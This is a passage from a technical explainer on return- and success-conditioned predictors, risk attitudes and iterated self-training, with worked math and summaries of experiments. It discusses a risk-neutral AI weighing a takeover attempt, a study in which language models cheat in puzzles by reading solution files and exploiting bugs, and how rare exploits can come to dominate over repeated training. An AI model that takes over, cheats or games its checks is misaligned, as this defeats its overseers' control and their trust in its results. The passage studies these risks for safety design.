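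Let the weight be exp(β × return), where β sets how strongly good outcomes count. This β is the reciprocal of the KL penalty strength that carried the same letter earlier, so a large β now means strong selection. The weight of an action is the average of exp(β × return) over its possible outcomes. If the returns follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ², this average is

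E[exp(β × return)] = exp(βμ + β²σ²/2)

Taking the logarithm and dividing by β turns the weight back into a score in points:

score = mean + β × variance / 2

Variance adds to an action's score, so a less predictable action scores higher than a more predictable one with the same mean. With β = 1, an action with a mean return of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 scores 0 + 9/2 = 4.5, while an action with a guaranteed return of 1 scores 1. If both had the same base probability, the predictor would take the volatile action 97 percent of the time, even though its average return is zero.

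Making β smaller doesn't solve the problem. The sure point scores higher when β is below 2/9, but selection is then so weak that the predictor hardly departs from the base policy. Even at the best value, β = 1/9, it takes the volatile action 48.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent before conditioning.

For returns that don't follow a bell curve, the formula is an approximation that holds when β is small. When β is larger, a single extreme outcome can determine the result. In the choice between banking and gambling, with β = 1, banking has a weight of e, or about 2.7. The gamble has a weight of about 221, nearly all of it from the 1 percent chance of 10 points, because exp(10) is about 22,000. The predictor therefore gambles 98.8 percent of the time, even though no threshold excludes the banked point.

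Levine attributes this to conditioning making lucky outcomes more common, along with good actions. The gamble pays off 1 percent of the time in reality but 99.6 percent of the time among the weighted runs. Choosing actions on that basis amounts to assuming some control over chance, with a penalty for changing the odds too much. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) describes the same assumption as an expectation that the next state will "conspire" to make good outcomes more likely.

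The remedy in Levine's review is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and change only the policy. An action's score then depends on the average value of what follows, and the policy chooses it with probability proportional to the exponential of that score. With β = 1, this lowers the gambling rate from 98.8 to 28.9 percent. Raising β to 5 lowers it to about 1 percent, whereas under exact conditioning a higher β brings it closer to 100 percent.

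*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore calls the optimism "an artifact of exact inference in the model, not a feature". This is a fair description for a researcher who can write down the environment's probabilities and hold them fixed. But a model that learns to predict actions from recorded runs and their returns doesn't represent those probabilities separately. Its data already mix good decisions with good luck, so predicting accurately produces the optimism.

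*Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence* (Ito and Kashima, 2024) describes a family of policies in which one parameter sets the attitude to risk, from risk-seeking through neutral to risk-averse. The exactly conditioned policy is the limit at the risk-seeking end. The paper also proves that the parameter makes no difference when each action has only one possible consequence. The KL-penalized language models from the previous section meet this condition if each text has a fixed reward, so their weights do not favour gambles even though they are also exponential.

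### How Russo's guarantee fits with the failures

Russo's guarantee that the success rate won't fall holds even for a predictor that always takes a bad gamble. When success means scoring 10 points, the base policy succeeds in 0.5 percent of runs and the predictor in 1 percent, but the average return falls from 0.55 to 0.1.

Russo concludes that the failures other researchers found, including those Paster and colleagues found in a gambling environment, come from a mismatch between the success criterion and the objective. His comparison of the old and new policies would not reveal this mismatch. With "10 points" as the success criterion, it would show a large improvement, because the policy has changed a lot and the success rate has risen.

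Suppose a chess player wants only to win and the designer conditions on winning, so the success criterion matches the objective. In a position where players win 49.1 percent of the time, an unsound sacrifice wins 20 percent of the time. Conditioning keeps the games in which the sacrifice won, but still reduces its probability to about two fifths of what it was in the data. The predictor therefore plays the sacrifice less often than the people in the data did, though more often than a maximizer, which never plays it. Luck alone doesn't make a gamble more likely than it was in the data. The success criterion also has to give the gamble's rare wins more weight than the objective does.

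Such a mismatch is easy to create when returns come in degrees. An operator who requests a particular return from a decision transformer is choosing a success criterion, usually without working out what it implies about risk. The best request also depends on the situation, since a target that a skilled player can reach reliably from one position may take extreme luck to reach from another. Russo's theorem identifies which criterion is safe, but faithful labels may produce little improvement, and the example with 100 arms shows why someone might prefer a threshold that is not quite safe.

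### Gambles that a maximizer takes

If the gamble pays 1,000 points instead of 10, its average is 10 points, ten times the value of banking. A maximizer then always gambles and gets nothing 99 times out of 100. A predictor conditioned on "at least 1 point" still gambles only 1 percent of the time, because 1 point and 1,000 points both count as success. With faithful labels, which now divide the return by 1,000, the predictor gambles 91 percent of the time. Faithful labels make it favour the action with the higher average, as the maximizer does, but the base policy still limits how often it gambles. If only 1 person in 1,000 had gambled, the predictor would gamble about 1 percent of the time, while the maximizer would still gamble every time.

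Taking this gamble is often right. Someone who can repeat it a hundred times will collect 1,000 points on average instead of 100, with a 63 percent chance of winning at least once. A funder of medical research may be in this position, and a predictor whose target is only "at least 1 point" would pass up valuable projects. The maximizer's preference is more worrying when a loss is permanent. Suppose a bet has a 51 percent chance of doubling a person's wealth and otherwise wipes it out. Each bet has a positive average return, so a maximizer of expected wealth stakes everything every time. After ten rounds, its expected wealth is 22 percent higher than at the start, but it has only a 0.12 percent chance of having anything left.

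An expected-return maximizer will risk any loss, however large or likely, if the prize is large enough. For example, it will choose a 1 percent chance of winning 1,000 points and a 99 percent chance of losing 9 over a guaranteed 1 point. If the prize is a million points, it will accept a 99 percent chance of losing 10,000.

The research organisation Forethought argues in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) that this makes risk neutrality dangerous in an AI whose goals differ from those of its developers. Its example is an AI that wants to make paperclips and can turn resources into them at a constant rate. The AI believes it has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe, and that it will have nothing if it fails. If it maximizes the expected number of paperclips, the attempt is worth half the universe to it. People who wanted it to cooperate would have to offer more than that, and it might not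 believe them.

Forethought proposes training AI systems so that additional resources matter less and less to them. It recommends a utility function of the form

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly its utility levels off. However rich the AI becomes, its utility never exceeds 1. In the main example, α is 0.01, a takeover attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, and the AI gives people a 51 percent chance of keeping a promise to pay it x dollars. The attempt is worth at most 0.5, so the AI cooperates if

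0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5

The smallest whole-dollar offer that satisfies this is $394. If the AI discounts future payments at 10 percent a year, that is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

An AI with these preferences would rather have a 51 percent chance of $394 than a 50 percent chance of the whole universe. Forethought admits that this looks unwise, but argues that the preferences are consistent and that a reflective AI would have no obvious reason to give them up. An AI that was too risk-averse might choose a near-certain theft of $10 over working for a larger but less certain payment. An AI that cared only about human welfare might also refuse useful instructions that slightly raised the risk of a catastrophe.

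The main uncertainty is whether training would work, because developers can offer an AI small gambles but cannot safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. Forethought reports that in initial experiments with language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. These results are some evidence about how the models would act, but weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do with a real opportunity to take over.

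Forethought's proposal concerns an agent's preferences about its own resources, but designers could use the same curve to label runs for a success-conditioned predictor. If a run with return y counts as a success with probability 1 − exp(−y), banking 1 point succeeds 63 percent of the time, while the gamble succeeds 1 percent of the time whether it pays 10 points or 1,000. If half the people in the data gamble, the predictor gambles 1.6 percent of the time in both cases. These rates change little if banking pays 0.99 instead of 1, whereas under a threshold at 1 point, banking would no longer count as a success.

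A curve that levels off removes the attraction of very large prizes, but it doesn't protect against a harmful act that almost always works. Forethought acknowledges that its own proposal has this limit, since an AI that is surer of a successful takeover than of being paid will choose the takeover, however risk-averse it is.

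## What experiments in games and driving found

In 2022 two research groups built tests in which luck matters, one with games and the other with simulated traffic. They compared return-conditioned predictors with value-based methods, which estimate the average return after each action and favour the actions with the highest estimates. These methods are the practical form of an expected-return maximizer, because a real system has to learn the averages from data.

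### A gamble that more data cannot fix

Paster and colleagues began with a game with one decision and three possible actions. The safe action always pays 1 point. A small gamble pays 1 point half the time and otherwise loses 6, averaging −2.5. A large gamble averages −5. The data come from a policy that picked each action a third of the time and so averaged −2.17 points.

Suppose an operator asks a model trained on these data for a return of 1. All of the safe runs and half of the small gambles ended with exactly 1 point, so two thirds of the matching runs were safe and one third were small gambles. A model that copies these proportions averages

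2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

The answer would be the same with unlimited data. Paster and colleagues trained three decision transformers on 100,000 recorded steps and chose the best request for each. The average was −0.02, which is consistent with the calculation given the standard deviation of 0.24 across the models.

This is a poor result for a game in which 1 point is always available, but about two points better than the base policy. Conditioning eliminated the large gamble, but the model still took the small one a third of the time, as in the data. If the operator had requested the prize of the large gamble, which no other action yields, the model would have taken that gamble every time and averaged −5. The same model can therefore do much better or much worse than imitation, depending on the request.

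### Conditioning on the average of similar runs

Paster and colleagues explain the failure with a theorem. Given unlimited data and a perfect model, a conditioned predictor can reliably meet a request if and only if the world behaves the same way in the runs that met the request as it does in general. The small gamble pays off half the time in general but every time among runs that returned 1 point, so the predictor can't reliably achieve a return of 1.

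ESPER has the operator request an average return instead of the return of a single run. One network sorts the recorded runs into clusters. A second network is trained to predict what the world will do next, with each run's cluster as an extra input, and the first is trained to make that input useless for the prediction. The clusters must also help predict the agent's own actions, since otherwise the first network could put every run in a single cluster. The clusters then separate runs by what the agent did, regardless of luck. ESPER replaces each run's return with the average return of its cluster and trains an ordinary return-conditioned predictor on the new labels. In the gambling game, each action can have its own cluster, with the labels 1, −2.5 and −5, so a request for 1 selects only the safe action.

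Two larger games tested whether this works when nobody can list every action and its average return. The first was Connect Four against an opponent that plays perfectly, except that it fails to block in the rightmost column 20 percent of the time. The first player can always force a win by playing perfectly, or can stack four pieces in that column, which works only if the opponent fails to block. Half of the recorded games came from a nearly perfect player and half from one who only stacked. The second game was a simplified version of 2048, a sliding puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. The player scores 1 point for building a 128 tile and nothing otherwise.

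The value-based method in the comparison was Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which lowers its estimates for actions that are rare in the data. The table gives each method's best average return. The maximum is 1 in every game.

| Game | Return-conditioned transformer | Return-conditioned plain network | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | −0.05 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
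| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In Connect Four, the return-conditioned transformer beat the value-based method. A rough calculation shows how conditioning can do well here even though some wins come from luck. Suppose the nearly perfect player and the stacker each play half the games, with a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1. If the nearly perfect player always wins and the stacker wins one game in five, the base policy averages 0.2. Because the stacker seldom wins, five sixths of the wins belong to the nearly perfect player. A predictor conditioned on winning therefore copies that player five times out of six and averages 0.73.

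The comparison with CQL is fragile, though. Paster and colleagues say the plain network performed similarly to the transformer, but it scored only 0.24 in Connect Four, well below CQL. Their text also gives 0.2 as the limit for a return-conditioned agent, which is close to the plain network's score but contradicts the 0.80 in their table.

The 2048 results are more consistent. The return-conditioned predictor did no better with 5 million recorded steps than with a twentieth as many, while ESPER came closer to the requested return as the data grew. However, ESPER needs a network that can predict the environment reasonably well, and its two competing networks are sensitive to their training settings. The same data can also be clustered in many ways, some of which work better than others.

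### Crashes in simulated traffic

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) studies a driving task in which bad luck causes an accident. A car follows another along a straight road for ten seconds. In half of the runs, the car in front brakes hard at the last possible moment and stops just before the 70-metre mark. In the other half, it speeds away. The following car cannot predict which will happen. It earns reward for the distance it covers and loses 100 points if it crashes. The data came from controllers of varying aggressiveness, some of which crashed.

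When asked for the highest return in the data, a decision transformer crashed every time the car in front braked, which happened in half of all runs. A model that imitated the same data without being asked for a particular return never crashed. The highest returns came from runs in which the car followed closely at speed and the car ahead happened not to brake, so asking for those returns led the decision transformer to copy aggressive driving that had succeeded by luck. A larger crash penalty would not have helped, because the runs with the highest returns contain no crashes.

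Requesting the average return of the best recorded controller made the car too cautious. It never crashed, but it didn't speed up enough when the road was clear. By trial and error, Villaflor and colleagues found a request with which the car scored 73.4 points without crashing, compared with 28.5 for the highest request and 58.0 for imitation. They considered the requested value arbitrary and expected it to be very hard to find in a more complicated environment.

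They also tested the Trajectory Transformer, which predicts whole runs, including other drivers' responses, and searches those predictions for one with a high return. With an aggressive search, it crashed in about 8 percent of runs because it sometimes chose a prediction in which both cars continued at full speed. The researchers compare this to a chess experiment by Ozair and colleagues (2021), in which a version of the program MuZero planned as if its opponent were an unknown part of the environment. That version played far worse than the usual one, which plans against the opponent's strongest replies.

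#### Planning against bad responses

Villaflor and colleagues' own method, the SPLT Transformer, trains one model of the driver and another of everything else on the road. Each model takes a short code as input. The driver's code might represent following closely or keeping a distance, and the other model's code might represent whether the car ahead brakes. Each model has at most 16 codes, so the program can predict the outcome of every combination, up to 256 in total. It finds the worst predicted return for each driving plan, chooses the plan whose worst return is highest, carries out the first action, and plans again. On the braking task, the method scored 78.5 points with no crashes, almost the same as the best recorded controller.

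The plans still come from recorded driving, but the method no longer takes into account how often good and bad luck occur. Suppose one action returns 10 points 99 percent of the time and −10 otherwise, while another returns either 4 or 6. The first averages 9.8 points, but a planner that considers the −10 outcome will choose the second. If the bad outcome is so rare that none of the 16 codes represents it, the planner will ignore it.

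The group then ran two tests in CARLA, a driving simulator. In the first, NoCrash, the models learned from about 300,000 steps of driving in one town and then drove 25 routes through dense traffic in another. A crash, a traffic violation or a timeout ends the attempt. The second, Leaderboard, adds lane changes and highways. Both tests included Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), a value-based method that avoids estimating the value of actions absent from the data.

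| Method | Braking task, successful runs | NoCrash, successful runs | Leaderboard, collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 100% | 95.3% | 4.6 |
| Decision transformer, highest return requested | 50% | 92.0% | 1.7 |
| Decision transformer, request tuned by hand | 100% | 96.0% | 1.5 |
| IQL | – | 99.0% | 2.1 |
| SPLT Transformer | 100% | 96.3% | 1.9 |

The two larger tests gave conflicting results. On NoCrash, the highest request led to more failures than imitation, and IQL had the fewest failures. On Leaderboard, the same request cut collisions from 4.6 to 1.7 per kilometre, slightly below IQL. The results may differ because a single autopilot produced the Leaderboard data, while the NoCrash data mixed cautious and aggressive drivers. If all the recorded driving has the same style, the runs with the highest returns may simply be the ones without accidents. The results are also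 too noisy to be conclusive, since the researchers trained each method three times and the 1.7 figure has a standard deviation of 1.9.

Most experiments on return conditioning measure only lost return, but these tests also count accidents. Because the reward included a penalty for crashing, they provide no evidence about harms that the reward leaves out. Tests of quantilizers examine those harms more directly.

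### When return conditioning is guaranteed to work

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener et al., 2022) proves that a return-conditioned policy comes close to the requested return under three assumptions. The data must include runs that reached that return from the same starting state. The requested return must fall at each step by exactly the reward received, which is how operators run a decision transformer. The environment must be nearly deterministic, meaning that at each step the probability of anything other than the usual result is at most a small number ε.

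The assumption about determinism becomes demanding in long tasks. Suppose a task has H steps, each worth at most 1 point. The chance of at least one surprise is at most εH, and a surprise can cost at most H points. Surprises can therefore lower the average return by up to

εH × H = εH²

With ε = 0.001, a 10-step task loses at most 0.1 of its 10 points in this way. A 1,000-step task could lose all 1,000 points, so the bound guarantees nothing. These figures assume the worst case, in which one surprise ruins the whole run. That happens half the time in the braking task. In other tasks, many small surprises largely cancel out.

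### Removing luck from the label

ESPER was one of several attempts to make return conditioning work in environments that are not nearly deterministic. In *Dichotomy of Control* (2022), Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues proposed conditioning only on what the agent can control. Their method learns a summary of each run's future that contains as little information as possible about the environment's random responses. They proved that the resulting policies achieve the return they are conditioned on, and in highly random tasks the policies outperformed ordinary return conditioning. Yang and colleagues also found a counterexample to the original proof behind ESPER. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem, which now requires a policy that remembers the whole run, though they report that policies without memory work well in practice.

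The method of Yang and colleagues remained weak at "stitching", which means combining the good first half of one recorded run with the good second half of another. A return-conditioned model has trouble with this because each label describes a whole run, so a brilliant opening is labeled as a loss if the player later blundered and lost the game.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *ACT*, address both luck and stitching by conditioning on advantage. The advantage of an action is the average return after taking it minus the average return from that state:

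A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

ACT first trains separate networks to estimate the two averages, usually written Q and V, from the data, then labels every recorded action with its estimated advantage. A transformer learns to predict the action from the history and the advantage. Another network estimates the largest advantage available in the data for each state, and the system uses this estimate as its request when it acts.

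In the gambling game, V is −2.17, so the safe action has an advantage of 3.17, the small gamble −0.33 and the large gamble −2.83. A small gamble gets the same label whether it wins or loses, so asking for the largest advantage leads to the safe action. The method can also give the brilliant opening in a lost game a high label, because the label depends on how games usually continue from there.

On the simplified 2048 game, ACT learned to build the 128 tile every time, which neither ESPER nor CQL had managed. ACT again did better than a decision transformer when Gao and colleagues added random noise to the movements of simulated robots. A cruder method, imitating the best 10 percent of runs, did worse the longer training continued, because the model fitted the lucky runs more and more closely.

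The main drawback is that someone has to estimate averages again, which success conditioning was supposed to make unnecessary. These estimates are hard to learn when the reward arrives late. Gao and colleagues changed four robot data sets so that each run received its whole reward at the last step. The decision transformer averaged 88.0 on the standard score, ACT 81.7, IQL 62.7 and CQL 13.4. For this test, ACT used a version of advantage that subtracts V from the run's actual return. This version handles late rewards better, but it also puts each run's luck back into the label. That did no harm in these tasks because chance played no part in them, but a task with both late rewards and a lot of luck would require choosing between the two versions.

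### What the repairs do to the prior bound

Conditioning on average results brings a predictor closer to an expected-return maximizer. In the invented chess position from earlier, only the rook sacrifice has the best available average result. A predictor conditioned on that result therefore plays the sacrifice every time, as the maximizer does, whereas conditioning on a win raised the sacrifice's probability only from 2 to 3.6 percent.

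The same thing happens with a harmful action. Suppose one player in a million tampers with the clock and therefore wins 95 percent of the time. Conditioning on a win raises the rate of tampering to about two in a million. Conditioning on an average win rate of 95 percent selects only the players who tampered. The prior bound then gives no protection, because reaching that average requires an action that only one player in a million chose.

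The base policy still has some influence. The predictor can't learn an action that never occurs in the data, and if several actions have the requested average, it chooses among them in the same proportions as people did. A modest request also preserves ordinary behaviour. For example, an operator who asks for an average of 50 percent in the chess position gets the knight move. ESPER might also group the few players who tampered with honest players, since it has a limited number of clusters. This would hide how well tampering works, though a more accurate method would reveal it.

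Russo's faithful labels also remove the advantage of lucky gambles, but they keep more of the bound's protection because they don't select only the actions with the best average. In the chess position, using them is equivalent to conditioning on a win, so the improvement and the increase in tampering are both small.

### Work since 2023

Choosing the target return remains a problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a decision transformer can imitate mediocre runs if the target is too low and go outside its training data if the target is too high. It cites Tatematsu and Wachi (2025), among others, on setting the target automatically.

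Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, found that many existing models barely respond to the requested return. In a simulated running task, models behaved almost identically whatever return the researchers requested. Such a model does little more than imitate its training data, so its good behaviour when asked for a high return is weak evidence that conditioning is safe.

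Their method, Q-ALIGN DT, also learns to estimate the average return after each action. During training, it randomly raises or lowers the requested return and penalizes the model whenever a higher request leads to an action with a lower estimate. Across nine data sets of simulated walking, running and hopping, it achieved higher scores than a decision transformer and reduced the typical gap between requested and achieved scores from 21.4 to 9.0, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance.

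Yang and Zhang also prove that as the requested return grows without limit, their model behaves like a maximizer. It chooses the action with the highest estimated return, regardless of how often people took that action, provided that the data cover every action. Very high requests, which they describe as standard practice in evaluating these models, can make a decision transformer behave erratically. Their experiments use standard locomotion and maze tasks, so they don't measure how well the method handles luck.

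*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, by Pranjal Rawat, includes a pricing simulation with random demand. A shop has 30 perishable items to sell over 20 periods and chooses one of ten prices in each period. Demand shifts between four levels, and each unsold item costs the shop $2. Every method learned from 500 recorded selling seasons in which the prices were already good.

Two return-conditioned methods, a plain network and a decision transformer, earned 97.0 and 96.3 percent of the best possible average, while CQL earned 92.6 percent. Luck did little harm here, probably because Rawat requested a return close to what the best policy earns on average, so the predictors didn't need unusual demand to reach it. But conditioning added almost nothing, since imitation alone earned 96.8 percent.

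When Rawat made the recorded prices nearly random, both return-conditioned methods fell to 86 percent. CQL stayed near 92 percent, and imitation, which here meant choosing the most common price in each situation, stayed above 95. A value-based method with no correction for rarely tried actions did worst at every level of randomness, earning between 17 and 27 percent. It chose prices whose value it had overestimated for lack of data, then used those overestimates to calculate other values. CQL prevents this by giving rare actions lower estimates, so the maximizer that succeeded in this test also depended on staying close to recorded behaviour.

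## How the limit weakens over many steps and many rounds

The prior bound covers a single choice, but a chess player makes about 33 choices in a game. If each could become twice as probable, the whole sequence could become 2^33 (about 8.6 billion) times as probable. An engineer who trains a model on its own wins also repeats the whole procedure each round. Whether the limit still holds depends on how much chance the task involves and how often the designer replaces the base policy with the result of the last round.

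### When the ratios cancel

At each step, conditioning on success multiplies an action's probability by the chance of success after the action, divided by the chance of success before it. Suppose a language model writes an answer in two parts, and one answer in ten is correct, so P(S) = 0.1. One first part raises the chance of a correct answer from 10 to 25 percent, so it becomes 2.5 times as probable. A second part that completes the answer correctly raises the chance from 25 to 100 percent, so it becomes 4 times as probable. The whole answer becomes 2.5 × 4 = 10 times as probable, which is 1/P(S).

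The same cancellation works for any number of steps. Let V1, V2 and so on be the chance of success under the base policy before each step. If an action fully determines the next state, the chance of success just after one action is also the chance just before the next, and a successful run becomes more probable by a factor of

(V2/V1) × (V3/V2) × … × (1/Vn) = 1/V1 = 1/P(S)

A run of a thousand steps therefore has the same ceiling as a single choice. If a quantilizer picks from the best half of actions at every step, its ratios don't cancel, so its ceiling doubles with each step and reaches 2^33 for a 33-step run.

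Chance breaks the cancellation. Let Q1 be the chance of success just after the first action, before the environment has responded. If the response is unlucky, V2 is lower than Q1, and the run's ceiling becomes

1/P(S) × (Q1/V2) × (Q2/V3) × …

with one factor for each response. Suppose that success stood at 25 percent after the first action in the example and an accident then cut it to 1 percent. The next action could become 100 times as probable and the whole run 250 times, instead of 10. Good luck lowers the ceiling by the same rule, but that is no help in the runs that went badly.

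### A mild method in a bad state

An invented task shows how large the effect can be. In 90 percent of runs, success is certain. In the other 10 percent, the system lands by chance in a bad state where the usual action always fails. A reckless action, which the base policy takes 1 percent of the time, succeeds half the time and otherwise causes a disaster.

Under the base policy, the success rate is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.9005, and disasters happen in 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0005 of runs, or 1 in 2,000. If the prior bound applied to whole runs, conditioning could raise the disaster rate by at most a factor of 1/0.9005, or 11 percent.

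But the system conditions again when it reaches the bad state. Everyone who succeeded from there took the reckless action, so the predictor always takes it. Disasters now happen in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 percent of runs, a hundred times the original rate. This increase is within the bound for a single choice, because the success rate in the bad state is only 0.5 percent, which allows a two-hundredfold increase.

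| System | Reckless action in the bad state | Success rate | Disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1% | 90.05% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Conditioned once, on a whole strategy | 1.06% | 90.05% | 1 in 1,900 |
| Conditioned again at each step | 100% | 95% | 1 in 20 |
| Maximizer of the success rate | 100% | 95% | 1 in 20 |
| Conditioned at each step, faithful labels, disaster counts −100 | 0.51% | 90.03% | 1 in 3,900 |
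| Maximizer of average return, disaster counts −100 | 0% | 90% | none |

A maximizer of the success rate behaves just like the predictor, because a 50% chance of success is better than none. A maximizer whose return is 1 for success, 0 for failure and −100 for a disaster avoids the reckless action, because that action's average return is −49.5. This reverses the usual ranking of the two methods. The maximizer is safer because its return counts the disaster. The predictor's success criterion leaves the disaster out, and its base policy doesn't make up for that. With Russo's faithful labels, which also count the disaster, the predictor becomes less reckless than the base policy.

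The second row of the table shows how to keep the original bound. Suppose each person in the data decides before the run what to do in the bad state, and 1 percent decide to be reckless. Their strategy succeeds 95 percent of the time, against 90 percent for the others, so conditioning on success before the run raises their share only from 1 to 1.06 percent. The system would then have to follow the strategy it drew, even after bad luck. A decision transformer instead predicts each action from the latest state and the return still required. A designer could also stop conditioning on success when its probability collapses, but this would mean giving up on some runs that a sensible action might have saved.

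The two-step shutdown button in the Shutdown Game is the same kind of case.

### The states that a new policy meets

Russo distinguishes the states that appear in the base policy's successful runs from the states the new policy reaches when it acts. In the invented task, the bad state appears in only 1 in 1,800 successful runs. The new policy reaches it in 1 run in 10, or 180 times as often, because it can't reproduce the luck that kept most successful people out of it.

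A network trained only on successes therefore has very little training data from the states where its choices are most dangerous. The bad state has a 57 percent chance of never appearing in 1,000 successful runs. The network's behavior there then depends on how it generalizes from other states, which may be better or worse than exact conditioning.

When a task involves chance, Russo's bound on the gap in success rate between a trained network and exact conditioning gains a factor for this mismatch. It becomes

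square root of (M × Δ / 2)

where Δ is the excess prediction loss on successful runs and M is the distribution-shift ratio, the largest mismatch between the two sets of states. For the bound to work, M has to divide how often the new policy meets a state by how often successful runs contain it, which gives 180 here. Russo's formula has this fraction the other way up, which would give 1.11. That version fails in the invented task. A network that stayed only 1 percent reckless in the bad state would have an excess loss of 0.0026 and succeed 4.95 percentage points less often than exact conditioning, while the bound would allow a gap of only 3.8. With M = 180, it allows 48 points, which is true but says almost nothing.

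Russo's claim that exact success conditioning can't induce dangerous distribution shift also concerns only the success rate. In the invented task, that rate rises from 90 to 95 percent while disasters become a hundred times as frequent.

Text generation alone doesn't have this problem, because the only effect of each token is to extend the text. Successful texts from the base model therefore have the same distribution as the texts that π+ writes, so M is 1 and the ceiling of 1/P(S) applies to the whole text. This no longer holds when a tool returns an error or a user sends an unexpected reply. It also holds only for one prompt at a time, because the prompt itself varies by chance. If nine prompts in ten are easy and the tenth can only be solved recklessly, the arithmetic is the same as in the invented task.

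Trained language models turn to shortcuts more often when honest success is unlikely. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave five models access to a file system while they played three puzzle games. One file contained the solution, and another contained the game's source code, with a bug that a player could exploit. The researchers then made the games harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. In most combinations of model and game, cheating increased steadily with difficulty. This is only indirect evidence, since the models were not strictly conditioned on winning, and each combination of model, game and difficulty had just ten runs.

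### Feeding successes back as training data

Conditioning can also become less mild when it is repeated. An engineer might collect runs from a model, train the model to imitate the successful ones, and then repeat the process with the newly trained model. Russo proved that no round can lower the success rate, but left open where the rounds eventually lead.

Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that for a broad class of tasks the process converges to the best policy available within the actions that the original base policy sometimes takes. In the long run, the base policy's exact probabilities don't matter, only whether they are zero. For a single decision, the probability of an action after k rounds is

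πk(a) = π0(a) × R(a)^k / Z

where R(a) is the action's success rate and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the base policy takes some action 0.1 percent of the time, and that action succeeds 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for other actions. Each round then multiplies the odds of taking the action by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

| Rounds | Probability of the rare action | Success rate |
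|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 50.04% |
| 1 | 0.18% | 50.07% |
| 6 | 3.3% | 51.3% |
| 10 | 26% | 60.5% |
| 12 | 54% | 71.5% |
| 15 | 87% | 84.8% |
| 20 | 99.2% | 89.7% |

A single round has a mild effect, consistent with the prior bound, but after twelve rounds the rare action is more common than all the others combined. Multiplying by R(a) twelve times is the same as conditioning on twelve successes in a row with the same action. Under the base policy, this happens about once in 1,900 attempts, so the bound no longer helps because it allows any action to become about 1,900 times as probable.

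The number of rounds a rare action needs to become common grows only with the logarithm of how rare it was at first. If the base policy took the action one time in a million instead of one in a thousand, the action's share would pass 50 percent after 24 rounds instead of 12. The gap in success rates matters much more. In Russo's example of two nearly equal options, raising the better one's share from 50 to 99 percent would take about 230 rounds.

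Brun and Sun's guarantee is weaker for tasks with many decisions. Their worst-case bound on the number of rounds needed grows as a power of the accuracy required, and the exponent can be arbitrarily large. Typical tasks may need far fewer rounds. A maximizer that knows the success rates of the options in a single decision needs only one step. Brun and Sun suggest that the slowness can be an advantage because it avoids drastic changes in behaviour.

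Slowness helps only if someone checks the frequency of rare actions between rounds. Over the first six rounds in the table, the success rate rises by little more than one percentage point, while the rare action becomes 33 times as common. An engineer who watched only the success rate would have little warning before the action became dominant, whether it was a better method or a way of cheating.

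#### When new actions enter the data

Brun and Sun's limit on which actions can appear assumes that nothing adds new ones. Online decision transformers, which continue to train on the runs they produce, keep some randomness in their actions to discover better ones. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) analyzes such systems mathematically, mixing each new policy with uniformly random choice. Every possible action then has some probability, even if the original base policy never takes it. If 1 percent of choices were random among 100 actions, an exploit that no person had ever used would start with a probability of 1 in 10,000. With the same 1.8-fold advantage as before, it would take over in about fifteen rounds.

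Štrupl and colleagues prove that repeated training of command-following agents reaches optimal behaviour in deterministic environments and comes close in nearly deterministic ones. With more randomness, a tiny change in the environment can cause a sudden jump in how often the agent reaches its goal. Brun and Sun's convergence result, however, covers tasks with randomness, probably because they use one measure of success throughout, while command-following agents pool runs collected under many different commands.

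### Policy gradients are the same process in small steps

Reinforcement learning is often presented as the alternative to imitating successes. Russo shows that for a yes-or-no reward, the two are closely related. Policy-gradient methods adjust a model's parameters in the direction that raises the success rate fastest. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, makes the actions in successful runs more probable, with each run's influence proportional to its reward. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the failed runs drop out, and what remains is imitation of the successful ones. At the moment when a round of imitation begins,

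direction that best imitates successes = (1/P(S)) × policy-gradient direction

The factor 1/P(S) changes only the length of the step. If the engineer takes many steps on the same successes, the model approaches π+, as in one of Brun and Sun's rounds. Taking one step and then collecting new runs is REINFORCE. Describing a model as "only imitating its own successes" therefore doesn't distinguish it from one trained by reinforcement learning.

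A gradient step moves the model in the same direction as a full round, but the speed can differ a great deal. In a model whose only parameter is the log-odds of the rare action, one full round adds log(1.8), or 0.59, to that parameter. One gradient step of size 1 adds 0.0008, because the action appears in so few of the runs. The number of rounds or steps is therefore a poor measure of how far a model has moved unless their size is also known.

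A KL penalty limits the total movement only if its reference model stays fixed. A penalty towards the original model keeps the same optimum, and so the same limit on every text, however long the training runs. If the engineer resets the penalty to the latest model after every round, the limit moves with the model.

### Would an exploit spread slowly or at once?

One proposal, online generative modeling, is meant to exceed human performance while keeping the safety of imitation. A model learns from human runs, acts while conditioned on a high reward, and adds its own runs to the data. The proponent expects new behaviour to spread gradually, which would give people time to notice a bad strategy and discourage it. A critic expects a capable model to switch to an exploit after seeing it once.

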